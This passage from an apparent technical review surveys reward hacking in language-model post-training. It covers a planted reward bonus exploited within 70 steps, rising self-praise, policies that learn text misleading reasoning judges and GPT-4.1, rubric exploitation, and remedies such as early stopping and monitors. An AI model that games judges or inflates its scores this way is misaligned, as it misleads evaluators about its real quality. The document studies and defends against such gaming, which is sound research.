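$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. By this formula, the gain peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$ and returns to zero at $e \cdot d^*$, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the best KL divergence must also depend on how many comparisons the reward model learned from.

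### A planted flaw

A trace lets a model plan its response, so it might also help the model find what the judge overrates. To test this, Bhaskar and colleagues gave the judge a known flaw. They repeated the GRPO training of the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B, but added half a standard deviation to the reward whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The table gives the percentage of outputs that contained the word.

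| Training step | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 40 | 3 | 15 |
| 70 | 19 | 96 |
| 100 | 95 | 96 |

Both models ended up using the word almost every time, but the model with traces did so about 30 steps sooner. This matters because the main RLMT runs lasted only about 120 steps. If a flaw were somewhat harder to find than this one, only the model with traces might exploit it before training ended, and the result would look like a benefit of thinking when compared with the direct-response baseline. The test covers one flaw and one starting model, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

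Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found that a model tends to first exploit the flaw that earns it the most rewards at the start of training. This depends on both how often the model already produces the flawed output and how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a judge accepts one kind of bad answer 90% of the time, but only 0.2% of outputs contain it, while it accepts another kind 30% of the time and 2% of outputs contain it. With 256 outputs per step, the first kind earns about 0.5 rewards per step and the second about 1.5, so the model should exploit the second kind before the first. This rule identified the right flaw in all 12 main runs in which hacking occurred, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six.

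The bonus for "absolutely" was automatic, so by this reasoning the model without traces should have exploited it first, because it used the word more at the start. The rule may not apply here, since Lyu and colleagues studied mathematics problems that the judge marked right or wrong. A trace could also give the model another way to arrive at the word, for example if the model learns to plan an emphatic tone. Bhaskar and colleagues don't report whether this happened.

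Wang and colleagues added less obvious biases to the reward. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with a bonus for one of four features: particular words, blessings, self-praise or a fixed format. Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and dataset, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started early when the feature was about as common in good responses as in poor ones, probably because training reinforced the feature along with the good responses that contained it. Self-praise was more common in poor responses at first, and hacking took more than 450 steps to appear on both datasets.

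### Natural signs of hacking

Bhaskar and colleagues also looked for hacking that nobody had deliberately introduced. They measured how ordinary GRPO training changed the warm-started Llama-3.1-8B's responses to the AlpacaEval and WildBench prompts.

| Change during GRPO | Without traces | With traces |
|---|---:|---:|
| Words per response | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points per response | +6.8 | +3.1 |
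| Responses ending with a question or offer to keep the user engaged | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Responses that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

Responses grew longer by almost the same amount in both models, so length can't explain much of the lead of the model with traces. Planning doesn't seem to have filled the responses with lists either, since bullet points increased about twice as much without traces. If the benchmark judges favour lists, that bias probably helped the baseline more.

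Self-praise is the clearest sign of hacking in the table, because telling readers that a response is thorough doesn't help them, whereas a list or a closing question can. It increased almost twice as much with traces as without, which could have inflated the benchmark lead of the models that used traces. When Wang and colleagues rewarded self-praise in instruction-following training, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, compared with 33.3 after the same training without the bonus. It scored higher on Arena-Hard, 10.5 compared with 8.5, so that benchmark didn't detect the damage. But the version trained on health questions did worse on both its own benchmark and Arena-Hard, so self-praise doesn't always raise a benchmark judge's scores.

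People also preferred this model's responses to the baseline's in the small blind test described earlier, which is weak evidence that self-praise doesn't fully explain the model's benchmark lead.

### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) investigated whether judges that reason are harder to exploit. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the gold-standard judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its scores. Some of these models learned to output only the score. Others, with up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to the gold-standard judge's.

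The researchers used these judges to train three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The training judge and gpt-oss-120b then both scored responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their score from gpt-oss-120b rose and then fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b score peaked higher and fell later, but policies trained with judges of every size ended up hacking them severely.

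When the Llama-3.1-8B policy was trained with the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, its score from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The researchers inspected 100 examples and found that the policy had learned to write text that consistently misled both gpt-oss-120b and the training judge. The judge's prompt already warned about outputs written to win a high score, and stronger warnings didn't help.

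The same outputs misled GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard version 2, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and below OpenAI's o3, but only 39.1% on the hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts, also by misleading the judge. These scores include style control, so correcting for length and formatting didn't expose the problem.

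The next table shows how closely several judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses (100 is perfect agreement) and what happened when the researchers trained policies using those judges.

| Training judge | Agreement | Gold-standard score of the policies |
|---|---:|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned without examples | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
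| 8B, reasoning learned without examples | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Kept rising |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses is a poor guide to how well it will work in training. The 4-billion-parameter judge with copied reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning did, yet the policies trained with the smaller judge received far higher gold-standard scores.

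Copying gpt-oss-120b's reasoning made the difference, but the small judges may have picked up its weaknesses along with its standards, rather than becoming better at judging. A policy that learned to exploit a small judge would then also have learned to exploit gpt-oss-120b. A second judge can reveal hacking only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

### What carries over to TPO and RLMT

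Liu and colleagues did not use DPO, and the policies they trained wrote no reasoning traces, so their study is more informative about judges than about the two main methods. ArmoRM and Skywork-Reward return a score without reasoning, like the judges in the study that led to hacking at every size. TPO's other judge, the Self-Taught Evaluator, learned from its own explanations, so it is closer to the reasoning judges that had no examples to copy.

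The main studies trained on far fewer outputs than the Meta and Yale study, in which a policy had learned from at least 1.2 million by step 1,200. That is roughly 20 times as many as in an RLMT run and more than seven times as many as in four rounds of TPO. The misleading outputs developed late in training, so the main studies probably stopped well before anything so extreme could appear. The planted-flaw test is a better guide to what can happen at their scale, and it suggests that a model with traces can fully exploit a simple flaw within 70 steps.

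DPO can over-optimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using seven settings of the KL penalty. Their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy, and closely followed Gao and colleagues' formula. With weak penalties, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data. Larger models were less prone to the decline. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so the models were exploiting more than a preference for long summaries.

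These runs used a fixed set of preferences, whereas TPO's judge labels new outputs in each round. Within a round, DPO can only spread tricks that already appear in its samples. If 1% of outputs contain a flaw that the judge overrates, eight samples per prompt will include at least one flawed output for about 8% of prompts, or nearly 400 of the 5,000 in a round. Picking the highest-scoring output favours the flawed ones, so the next round starts from a model that produces the flaw more often. Online training repeats this cycle every few updates, so it can find and amplify flaws faster.

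### How well the remedies work

Longer reasoning by the judge helps up to a point. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote about 43, 200 and 980 tokens before scoring. Policies trained with the 43-token judge showed more severe hacking, while the 200-token judge generally led to better gold-standard scores. The 980-token judge led to the highest scores, but the policies earned them by misleading gpt-oss-120b. Reasoning also takes a lot of compute, and the researchers needed as many machines to run the judge as to train the policy.

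Rubrics (lists of criteria for each prompt) did not prevent hacking in that study, even though gpt-oss-120b wrote them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) help to explain why in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, then had three frontier models check the verdicts. On the medical questions, all three models rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met since the previous check, rising from 39% to 65%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

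A stronger judge therefore removed much of the problem, but the criteria caused another. With the rubric, the three models preferred the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b to the untrained model on 86% of medical prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78%. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded responses for including particular content, and less than 9% went to accuracy or avoiding faults. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Training a model on WildBench's checklists could have the same effect.

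Yang and colleagues made rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earned a reward every time. Ignoring about half the criteria raised the average score Sonnet gave Qwen3-8B on science questions late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. The score still fell by 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change.

Stronger reward models raised chat scores in the RLMT experiments, so they are worth using whether or not they prevent hacking. However, they don't preserve all of the trained model's other abilities.

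Penalties for moving away from the reference policy have worked less well in practice than theory suggests. Liu and colleagues tried four KL penalties, from 0.001 to 0.1, with their largest non-reasoning judge, and hacking occurred with all of them. RLMT used 0.001, the lowest of these. In the DPO experiments on summaries, by contrast, the decline came mainly when the model had moved far from the reference policy, so a larger β should help, though it would also limit how much the model can improve.

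Stopping early, or running few rounds, avoids the later decline if researchers know when to stop. The training judge can't tell them. In all four of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, its score was highest at or near the end, even when the panel's score had peaked much earlier. The researchers found a signal that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric C in the policy's prompt, sampled responses y and compared their average log-probability per token without and with the rubric:

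$$\Delta = \ell(y \mid x) - \ell(y \mid x, C)$$

The gap, Δ, is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same responses without the rubric as it would with it. Within each run, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or higher, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The measure requires a rubric for each prompt, and nobody has yet shown that it works for DPO or for models that write reasoning traces.

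A judge from another model family is better for evaluation than the training judge, and a panel is better still, but GPT-4.1's verdicts in the Meta and Yale study show that neither guarantees a sound result. Comparing outputs from different stages of training can reveal problems that the scores don't show. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that made these comparisons using only training logs, and it detected the start of hacking in all six runs where hacking occurred. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of those runs.

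Human review is the most useful check on a panel of judge models, because the models might share the same weaknesses. A small sample may be enough to catch the worst cases. Liu and colleagues read about 100 outputs and discovered why a model had scored near the top of a benchmark.
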